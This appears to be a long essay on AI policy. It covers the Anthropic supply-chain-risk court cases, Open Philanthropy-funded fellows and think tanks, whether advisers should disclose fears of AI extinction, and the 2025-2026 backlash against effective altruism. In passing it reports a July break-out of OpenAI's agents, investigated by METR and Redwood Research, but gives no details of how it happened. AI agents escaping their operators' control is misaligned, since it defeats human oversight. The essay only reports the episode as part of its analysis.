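The email wasn't in the administrative record. Lin admitted it because the record already contained significant evidence of pretext, which counts as bad faith under the exception Furman had used. She said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. Pretext was only one of her grounds. She also found that the designation punished protected speech, denied Anthropic a chance to respond, skipped steps Congress required, and didn't fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

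Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. A commander might reasonably worry about that uncertainty regardless of what Hegseth had written online.

The federal appeals court in Washington largely agreed with this view on 25 September, in a separate case. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the second designation there. The judges upheld it by two votes to one, finding "ample support" because Anthropic itself says it builds restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They saw no reason to doubt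 the company's "noble intentions", but under this statute the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

Much of the difference comes from how they read the statute. Lin thought the government needed some reason to fear sabotage, and there was little evidence that it feared any. The Washington judges read the statute as possibly covering an openly declared restriction. On that reading, the stated reason is much harder to call contrived, because nobody disputes that the restrictions exist. The friendly email also looks less odd if the danger lay in the restrictions, since a contract that removed them would have removed the danger. But the government weakened that defence in the California case by saying it feared that Anthropic would secretly alter its models whatever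 the contract allowed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the panel had ignored "straightforward evidence" of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive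 since 2018. Until the court decides whether to rehear the case, the designation that Lin struck down stays void and the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

### Where the doctrine stops

Lin could examine the Pentagon's reasons because the Administrative Procedure Act covers agencies, but the Act doesn't cover Congress. If a member of Congress had introduced the reporting rule as a bill and said it was entirely about China, no court could have struck it down because he privately feared extinction. When judges review an ordinary economic law, they ask whether a legislature could have had a reasonable ground for it, and the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that it doesn't matter whether that ground was the legislature's actual reason. Judges do look at motive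 when a law is said to discriminate by race or religion, but fear of extinction isn't a discriminatory motive.

The Act doesn't cover the president either, as the Court decided in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), another dispute about the census. Opponents could therefore have challenged the rule that the Commerce Department would have made under Biden's order as arbitrary, but not the order itself. People can still sue the agencies that carry out a president's order. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, but she ruled against most of the agencies that had obeyed him because they had helped to punish the company for its speech.

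Export controls are much better protected from such challenges. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, so challengers have little left beyond constitutional claims and the argument that the agency had no power to act at all. The same bureau wrote the chip controls and the proposed reporting rule. A court could have struck down the reporting rule over a contrived reason, but chip controls with an equally contrived reason would almost certainly have survived. Many of the same people supported both policies, and courts are less able to check their reasons for the chip controls, where they have had more success.

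The doctrine also does not apply to advisers outside government. If a think tank's staff give the bureau an argument about China that they consider weak, and the officials find it convincing, the officials' reason is genuine and the rule stands. A judge may find the think tank's paper in the administrative record, but she has no grounds to ask what its staff feared or who paid them to write it.

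## Fellows and think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy

Journalists can ask who pays a think tank's staff and what those staff fear, which judges usually can't. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that the funder was "covertly wielding influence".

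"Covertly" could mean that people hid where the money came from, what they were proposing, or what they believed about AI, and the evidence differs for each.

### Horizon and its fellows

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people who know about AI or biotechnology, helps them find a year or two of work in government or a think tank, and pays them while they are there. It grew out of a fellowship run under Open Philanthropy's name. Open Philanthropy gave $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort. Good Ventures, another non-profit run by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner.

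Bordelon found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who planned to require AI companies to get licences, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the defence, homeland security and state departments and for two congressional committees that would shape AI rules. Open Philanthropy had said in its call for applications, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, that congressional fellows would help with "drafting legislation".

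Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's office didn't reply.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask the programme's ties. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying foreign policy staff on Capitol Hill through a supposedly separate foundation.

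The funding was public. Open Philanthropy had published the names of the 2022 fellows alongside their host organisations, and Bordelon took several of his facts from Horizon's website. But Skaggs's comparison still has some force, because everybody in Congress knows what AIPAC wants, while the name "Horizon Institute for Public Service" gives no hint of what its first funder wanted. To find out, a senator had to look up the fellowship, then its funder, then the funder's priorities.

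### Did the programme choose people who feared catastrophe?

The best evidence that it did is a Google document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. According to Bordelon, the document said that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect applicants "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 this language was no longer on Horizon's page about the fellowship.

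The two statements are compatible. Someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and think most of them are exaggerated, just as many good terrorism researchers think the threat of terrorism is exaggerated. But people who consider a subject science fiction seldom apply to spend a year on it, so a programme can end up with mostly worried fellows without rejecting anyone for not being worried.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, that its fellows held diverse views about them, and that it didn't steer anyone towards particular congressional offices. He also said Horizon was now independent of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money still came from the funder.

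He replied at more length in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), saying that he had run the project independently from the start and that Open Philanthropy had taken it in because he had no legal entity of his own. He said Horizon didn't pass policy positions on to fellows and refused money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and the government's free Covid test programme.

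Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, agreed that Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to the funder. He said that even then Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". That may accurately describe who did the work, but according to the funder's 2022 page, a fellow could stay for a second term only if Open Philanthropy, the fellow and the host all agreed, so on paper it had a say in who remained.

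Levine also said that Open Philanthropy funds many people in AI policy "who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". He was talking about all its grantees in the field, so the remark doesn't show what the fellows believed. The only evidence of that is Zwetsloot's statement and some indirect signs. The Washington Examiner found that some fellows had published essays criticising the apocalyptic arguments or opposing heavy regulation. It counted nine fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. Cause IQ, a website that compiles charities' tax filings, lists Michael Kratsios as a member of Horizon's board. He became President Trump's science adviser in 2025.

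However, an effective altruism website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading "Global catastrophic risks", which presumably attracted people who worry about them. Horizon's fellows are probably more worried about AI than the average congressional aide, but a particular fellow may well not fear extinction.

### RAND, Georgetown and Alstott's email

Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks were much larger than its spending on the first fellows. It gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021, which was almost all of CSET's funding. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, to spend as RAND's president, Jason Matheny, saw fit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received several grants, one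 for its researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Bordelon didn't give the amounts.

All three institutions defended their independence. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from a broad range of sources. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesperson, said strict guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He also dismissed the worry that work on catastrophic risks would crowd out work on present harms.

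These replies answer the charge that money changed a researcher's conclusions. A funder can also have influence by choosing people who already agree with it and paying for more of their work. Matheny wrote about human extinction in 2007, long before Open Philanthropy gave RAND these grants. Even if RAND's guidelines had worked perfectly, Washington would still have heard more from people who thought as he did.

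The detail that looks most like concealment is an email from Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND who had worked in the Biden White House. On 19 April 2023 he sent a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI systems to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He said he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and that it was "not a RAND report", and he asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Hiday confirmed the email and told Politico that Alstott wanted the document kept quiet because it wasn't final.

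This is a reasonable explanation for hiding an unfinished text from the public. It explains less well why he wanted his name kept off the internet, though he may have feared that people would treat his own ideas as RAND's. Forty people who write laws already had the unfinished proposal, while the companies it would affect and the people who might object to it couldn't read it. OliviaJ, the Washington adviser in the 2023 dialogue, had a rule against asking others to downplay one's associations. Alstott came close to breaking it when he asked the recipients not to say who had written the proposal.

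He hid a policy proposal, but not his view of the danger. In September 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially in biology. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Matheny also openly recommended licensing, before the House science committee and in the *Washington Post*. Anyone who accuses the two men of secret lobbying can cite the email, but by the autumn they were not hiding their concern from Congress.

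### RAND and the executive order

A few days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, Matheny told RAND staff that the institute's work had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described RAND's larger role in a letter to Matheny of 13 September 2024, which the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico had reported in December 2023 that RAND's senior information scientist, apparently Alstott, and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which made companies report on large models. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

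Both descriptions could be accurate, since an official can call a text substantial even if its author thought of it as a first suggestion. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony. That overlap is good evidence that RAND's ideas reached the White House, but RAND had published those ideas six weeks before Biden signed the order.

The White House knew who had written the drafts, so RAND didn't deceive the people it was advising. The public knew less, because a president's staff can use an outside draft of an executive order without publishing it, whereas outsiders' comments on a proposed agency rule are usually public. Once Biden had signed the order, RAND could have published its drafts with little downside, and readers would have seen which parts of section 4 came from RAND.

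Cruz suspected a different motive. He thought the administration was using AI safety as a pretext to spy on Americans and restrict their speech, and he cited RAND papers on misinformation. He gave no evidence that this was why anyone at RAND wanted companies to report large training runs, and one of his footnotes cited a RAND article titled "Is AI an Existential Risk?" He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Moskovitz and Tuna finance it. Open Philanthropy did have ties to both companies, since it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

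Cruz gave Matheny two weeks to explain RAND's part in the order. He also wanted the names of everyone at RAND who had advised the government on it, everyone RAND had since hired from the government, and everyone whose work at RAND had been funded by another organisation since January 2021.

### Ben Buchanan's salary

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* described how another adviser, Ben Buchanan, had entered government. Its reporters got documents about him through the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan directed CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI. Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought Buchanan in during that time to help with AI policy. Buchanan later became one of the main designers of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

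While Buchanan worked in the White House, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. So taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, ultimately paid for his time there. His connection to Open Philanthropy was that it had funded the centre he came from.

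The Examiner pointed out that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic at about the time Buchanan entered the White House, and that in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls. It acknowledged that these ties didn't mean CSET or its donors had dictated Buchanan's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

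Buchanan replied that he had spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe and trustworthy. He said he had taken leave from his professorship to serve, had scrupulously followed the legal and ethics rules, and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and Trump had used it to hire AI experts too.

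His reply fully answers the question of whom he worked for. Neither the reply nor the documents the Examiner described show whether he feared human extinction, so inferring from CSET's donor that he did would be a guess. Nothing in the article suggests that he hid such a fear.

### Other people's fellows

Zwetsloot and Levine both defended Horizon by pointing to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which also place technical experts in Congress. The programmes work in much the same way. Sponsors pay for the fellows, the fellows choose among the offices that want them, and the offices direct their work. Impala, another website that compiles charity data, lists donations from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

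The difference is how narrow the sponsor's interest is. AAAS represents scientists in every field, and many of its congressional fellows are funded by learned societies, whose interest in research funding is obvious from their names. Open Philanthropy set up its programme around AI and biotechnology, two technologies it believed could cause a catastrophe. Stretton's objection would also apply to a physics society whose fellow drafts a bill on physics budgets, but nobody seems to find that alarming, because people more readily trust a sponsor whose interest they already know.

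Eric Schmidt's funding of White House staff, which Politico reported in March 2022, raised more serious questions about money. Winters (2022) summarises Politico's findings in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Schmidt Futures, the former Google chief's philanthropic initiative, had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the White House science office, where he became chief of staff. Others there had similar arrangements. The office's own lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

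Schmidt owned stakes in several AI companies, including one that sells AI to the armed forces. He had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended spending much more on AI to compete with China. The commission refused to open its meetings and records to the public until EPIC sued and a court ordered it to. The 38-page disclosure of his financial interests stayed secret.

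Schmidt had a direct financial interest in the policies he recommended, and the public couldn't read his declaration. Horizon published its fellows' names. If the test is undisclosed money, Schmidt's case is clearly worse. Yet in 2025 he co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which warns that AI could kill everyone. In 2022, a complete list of his investments would have shown that he might profit from an arms build-up, but not whether he was worried about extinction, or how much.

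### What the rules require

American rules about outside influence are mostly about money, and they vary with the job a person does.

| Person or body | What the rules require | Would the public see Open Philanthropy's money? |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow in a Senate office | The supervisor reports who pays the fellow and how much | They would see Horizon's name but not its donors |
| Fellow in a House office | Ethics guidance tells offices not to give fellows work that benefits the sponsor | Not through this guidance |
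| Outsider on loan to an agency | Conflict-of-interest law bars work affecting the finances of the person or the home employer | Rarely |
| Witness before a House committee | The witness lists related federal grants and money from foreign governments | No |
| Witness before a Senate committee | Committees set their own rules | Usually not |
| Think tank or other charity | It files a public tax return but can leave out donors' names | Only if the donor reports the grant |

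When Matheny recommended licensing to the House science committee, the committee's rules required him to disclose RAND's federal contracts but not its $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The rules would have required him to disclose even a small grant from a foreign ministry.

Staff on loan to agencies are the hardest to trace. In July 2024 Cruz asked four agencies for details of outsiders they had borrowed to carry out Biden's AI order. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he complained that agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office. He was right that this makes the loans hard to oversee, whoever is president.

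Foreign think tanks may also have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires certain foreign organisations to disclose information about their operations if they engage in political activity, according to FedScoop. In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) says the Centre had lobbied federal lawmakers and officials about AI and helped organise a policy conference in San Francisco. Cruz's allegation rested on where the Centre was based, not on what its staff thought about AI.

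Grantable, which compiles tax returns, counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures and $14 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The last two manage accounts for wealthy donors and don't have to disclose whose money they pass on. The figures are incomplete because returns appear late, but they suggest that outsiders can't identify the original donors of nearly half the money. Some of those donors may have nothing to do with effective altruism. Horizon could clear this up by publishing a list of its donors.

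### Money and belief

Suppose the aide who wrote the memo about reporting large training runs was a Horizon fellow. A colleague who looked up who paid her salary would find Horizon and could trace part of its money to Good Ventures. Because Open Philanthropy's website listed AI under "Global Catastrophic Risks", he might conclude that she feared extinction. He would be right about her but wrong about another fellow who thought the idea was silly. If the senator's office had paid her instead, her funding would have given him no sign of that fear.

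Rules about money therefore reveal beliefs only by accident, which the defenders' best argument makes clearer. Critics told Bordelon that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy, from smaller rivals. Levine replied that such rules would burden the richest companies most, and that it was "misguided" to think the funder or its grantees wanted to make money. Some evidence supports him. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June, so people in Open Philanthropy's network were asking for something that a company Moskovitz had invested in didn't appear to want. But Sam Altman of OpenAI did want it.

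If Levine is right, the people in the network were acting on their beliefs about AI, not seeking profit. Moskovitz described his own motives this way, telling Politico that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he funds non-profits, to address "safety and security issues around transformative AI coming to market". If so, their beliefs matter more, because they explain what the network did. A senator could read a complete list of grants and still not know whether the person drafting his bill wanted safer products or thought that everyone might die.

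### Should staff have to disclose what they fear?

There is a reasonable case for requiring people who advise on AI policy to say whether they think AI could cause human extinction. The senator could have predicted which amendments the aide would resist by knowing her fears about AI, but not by knowing who paid her salary.

A rule could also stop officials from counting one opinion several times. A senator might hear about a danger from a fellow in his office, then from a RAND witness, then in a CSET report, and think that three independent sources had reached the same conclusion. If one funder supported all three partly because they already shared its concerns, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, complained to Bordelon that the network's members were "so homogenous in their ideology". She may have exaggerated,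 since some fellows publish work disputing extinction arguments, but the senator couldn't tell from the grants alone whether she was right.

But such a rule would be very hard to write, because somebody would have to decide how much fear of extinction must be disclosed. If the threshold were a 10 percent chance, about half of AI researchers would have to disclose, if Aaron Scher's loose summary of the surveys is right. If it were 50 percent, most of the people Bordelon wrote about might not have to. Nobody could check the answers either. A fellow who feared extinction and wanted to hide it could say 2 percent, so the rule would mostly expose honest people.

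It would also be unfair to ask advisers only whether they fear extinction. An adviser who thinks AI will soon cure most cancers may believe that each month of delay causes thousands of deaths, which is as strong a reason to fight an amendment as the aide's. Another may believe that whichever country builds superintelligence first will rule the others. Neither would appear on a list of people who fear extinction, but either belief might surprise a senator who had hired them for technical advice.

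The most serious objection is that a government could use the answers against the people who gave them. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, and investigators came to treat membership of certain organisations as evidence of disloyalty. The comparison is plausible for AI. The defence secretary cited effective altruism's "rhetoric" when he declared Anthropic a danger to the supply chain, and Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. If an agency kept a register of staff who held that fear, a new administration could quickly dismiss them all. People who expected this would stop saying what they thought, and officials would know less about their advisers than they do now.

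The Constitution forbids religious tests for public office, and federal law protects most civil servants from political ones. Fear of extinction isn't a religion and may not count as a political opinion, but the reason for those protections applies here too. An official's job is to carry out the law, and a supervisor can judge her work without knowing what she fears.

A senator, by contrast, may hire people because they share his politics and dismiss them if they don't, so he already asks candidates about their opinions. He is free to ask a Horizon fellow which dangers from AI worry her most and what she would do about them. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice about the next cohort, describes Horizon's fellows as "fully supervised and directed by their host organization". A host that directs a fellow's work has good reason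 to ask, and she owes it a truthful answer. She should also tell the senator, without being asked, when her advice depends on a fear he doesn't know about.

She owes this duty to the person she advises, so it creates no register that a hostile official could seize. But it does little for the public, who can't attend the interview. Organisations can tell the public their purpose without exposing any employee. Horizon could say on its front page that its first funder cares most about catastrophic risks, that it doesn't require fellows to agree, and how much of its money still comes from that funder. RAND could do the same at the top of each paper on AI. Readers would then know why the work was funded, though they would still have to judge the argument.

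## What it costs when undisclosed motives come to light: the backlash of 2025 and 2026

An adviser who keeps quiet about her fear of extinction avoids an awkward meeting but risks a worse one later if somebody finds out. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, his 2023 dialogue with OliviaJ, Oliver Habryka feared "some McCarthy-esque immune reaction" to effective altruists in the American and British governments. He worried that people would notice that an intense social group with a shared ideology had gained enormous power and, unable to tell who belonged to it, would suspect everyone.

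Habryka also thought the lost trust would be very hard to win back, because people who catch you managing information once will assume you are still doing it. OliviaJ was less worried, and thought Politico's reporting on the network that autumn had so far blocked very little of anyone's work. Both were glad of the reporting, though she wished the people concerned had told the story themselves before a reporter found it.

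Habryka was right that a backlash would come. Three years later, the Pentagon was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. He also expected hidden ties to cause the backlash, and whether they did depends on what the accusers of 2025 and 2026 uncovered.

### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI adviser until he lost the post in March 2026. According to the partisan site Freedom Bunker, he said on his podcast in May 2025 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a pattern of turning legitimate concerns into sensational headlines. Sacks accepted that superintelligence beyond human control was a legitimate worry, but he thought there was no evidence for the level of alarm and suspected "an agenda". In October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means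 an industry getting its regulators to serve it, and the suspicion here is that Anthropic wants rules that it can afford and start-ups can't. Fortune (2025) reported that by November he was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires.

Little of this had been hidden. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and Open Philanthropy published its grants. Sacks inferred a motive from the fact that Anthropic might gain. Anthropic replies that the bills it supports exempt smaller developers. Truthout, a left-wing news site, reported that the company helped weaken some key safeguards in California's law before backing it. A company hoping to burden small rivals with heavy rules would have had little reason to weaken them, though doing so does look self-interested.

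The blogger thezvi also objects, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current employees from discussing extinction in public, and that the most worried ones feel they have to resign before they can talk. That would be odd if the companies were running a scare campaign. He is sympathetic to the people Sacks accuses, but anyone can check that several of them did resign. Sacks has an interest too, since venture capitalists own shares in the start-ups that would have to comply with new rules.

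In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. He called the "self-regulating" part "a total fig leaf" for a government agency that would approve models before release. This is a better kind of accusation because readers can check who would control the body. On 30 November Amodei published an essay that openly asked for government power to block the training and release of models, so if he had been hiding that aim before, he no longer was. Sacks then complained that Anthropic's lobbyists were pushing for something different from what Amodei wrote. That would be a serious inconsistency, and lobbying records could help test the claim, but Freedom Bunker quotes no example.

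### "The whole thing is a hoax"

The government's own campaign began in September 2026, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and an essay in which Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, which denied the danger and also accused people of spreading a story they knew was false. He revealed no hidden document or payment. According to Free Press Journal, he also said his administration had already stopped AI "people" from doing "bad" things, but he didn't explain what he meant.

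The actions of the people Trump accused count against his accusation. Coxon had left his job, and Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind the following week, saying that humanity might be running out of time. Their beliefs may be wrong, but people seldom give up good jobs for beliefs they are only pretending to hold. Trump also had his own reasons for wanting the subject to go away. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that his administration feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that depended on AI companies.

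Trump's allies attacked the effective altruism movement itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian", according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. A week later, a memo circulated in the White House. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", and his complaints also included abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds.

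Effective altruists had already published much of this themselves, including their arguments about shrimp, which are on their public forum. The memo's author took what a small movement says to its members and repeated it to people who would find it repellent. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, thinks the attack had little to do with shrimp. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he traces the hostility to the part of the movement that worries about extinction.

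Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made the most developed argument. In a September essay for The Free Press, he claimed that effective altruism drives the AI safety movement and that its adherents want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reported that on X he compared them to Marxist-Leninists. He wrote that the old vanguard claimed to know where history was inevitably going, that the new one claims to know where it is probably going, and that both conclude an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good.

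That is a fair worry about experts, but it would apply even if no one had hidden anything. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators, government action and international agreements in a public essay. Sankar's evidence of concealment was Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder, who spoke of protecting humanity while stealing billions from his customers. That case shows that a person can use the movement's language to cover a crime, but Sankar would need evidence about Coxon or Amodei to show that either of them is doing the same. Sankar's company sells software to the armed forces, so he also had a commercial reason to oppose anything that might slow their adoption of AI.

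### The Stanford Review's investigation

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, tried to supply the evidence. It alleged that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown by exploiting the July break-out of OpenAI's agents, Coxon's resignation, and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 laboratory employees signed.

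Most of the Review's evidence was already public. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the letter, and the Review took its list of Encode's funders from Encode's own disclosures. It found out where people used to work, which campaigns they had donated to, and what year they had opened accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, often under their own names. It even reported whom one researcher used to date.

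The closest thing to a discovery is the timing of Coxon's announcement. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people, including Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly planned the day, as companies plan product launches, and some people probably knew about it in advance. The timing would be damaging if he had claimed to have posted on impulse, but the Review doesn't report that he did.

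The rest is inference from association. If many people have worried for years that AI agents might escape, they will all react when some do, whether or not anyone organises them. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who run rival laboratories, endorsed Amodei's call within hours. The Review ends by suggesting that AI safety may be a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", but doesn't say what those are.

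It is fair to ask how independent the outside investigation of the break-out was. METR and Redwood Research, which published it in August, share funders and personal ties with many of the people who then cited it. They were independent of OpenAI but not of the AI safety movement, and a senator reading the report would want to know both. Crozier (2026) made a similar complaint in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

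Habryka had also predicted the Review's method. An accuser who suspects people just for having an old forum account has given up on finding out who did what.

### Anthropic keeps its distance

Anthropic's leaders did play down their association with effective altruism. In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles that guide Claude, said it was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also insisted he isn't a member of the movement.

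Even so, Anthropic has close ties to effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, one of the movement's first organisations, and later led Open Philanthropy. He was once Dario's roommate, is now married to Daniela, and works at Anthropic. Bankman-Fried was an early investor in the company, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. *Time* reported in 2024 that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had links to the movement.

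All of this was public. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it disclosed on its website that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario and was engaged to Daniela. The distancing didn't hide any fear either, since Dario had often written and spoken about the danger of losing control of AI.

The remarks may also have been literally true. Someone can share a movement's worries, marry one of its leaders and still not call herself a member. OliviaJ had complained in 2023 that journalists mentioned a link to effective altruism only as a mark against people, and Habryka thought many had good reasons to drop the label. But the remarks fail the onion test, because a reader who knew only the *Wired* quotations would guess that the connection was slight and be surprised to learn about Karnofsky.

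The denials then became part of the story. The Standard's article opens with Dario saying that he is not part of the movement, then turns to the people around him who are. The White House memo called the same ties "the Anthropic knot". Suppose Daniela had told *Wired*, "My husband helped found this movement, many of us share its worry about AI, and we disagree with it about other things." Trump's allies would still have attacked the company, because they dislike its policies, but they would have had less to expose.

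### Experiments on exposed motives

Psychologists have tested small versions of this. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers et al., 2017) examines paltering, which means misleading people by saying true things. For example, a seller who expects flat sales next year might answer a buyer's question about future growth by saying that sales have grown steadily for ten years. Over two pilot studies and six experiments, palterers believed they had told the truth, but their partners felt deceived when they found out. Palterers got better deals than honest negotiators, but they were more likely to end up with no deal and a damaged reputation.

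Partners judged paltering especially harshly when it came in reply to a direct question. That suggests the aide risks more by giving her evasive reply about terrorists than by leaving extinction out of her memo.

Exposure can also hurt the funder. In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, Pfau and colleagues (2007) showed people material from groups with public-spirited names that companies had secretly set up. The groups shifted opinion while people didn't know who was behind them, but the companies' reputations suffered once people found out.

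Disclosing a funder at the start also has a downside. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. Each summary listed the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or listed no funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the listed funder was a company as when it was the NIH. Doctors discounted company-funded trials even when they were well designed.

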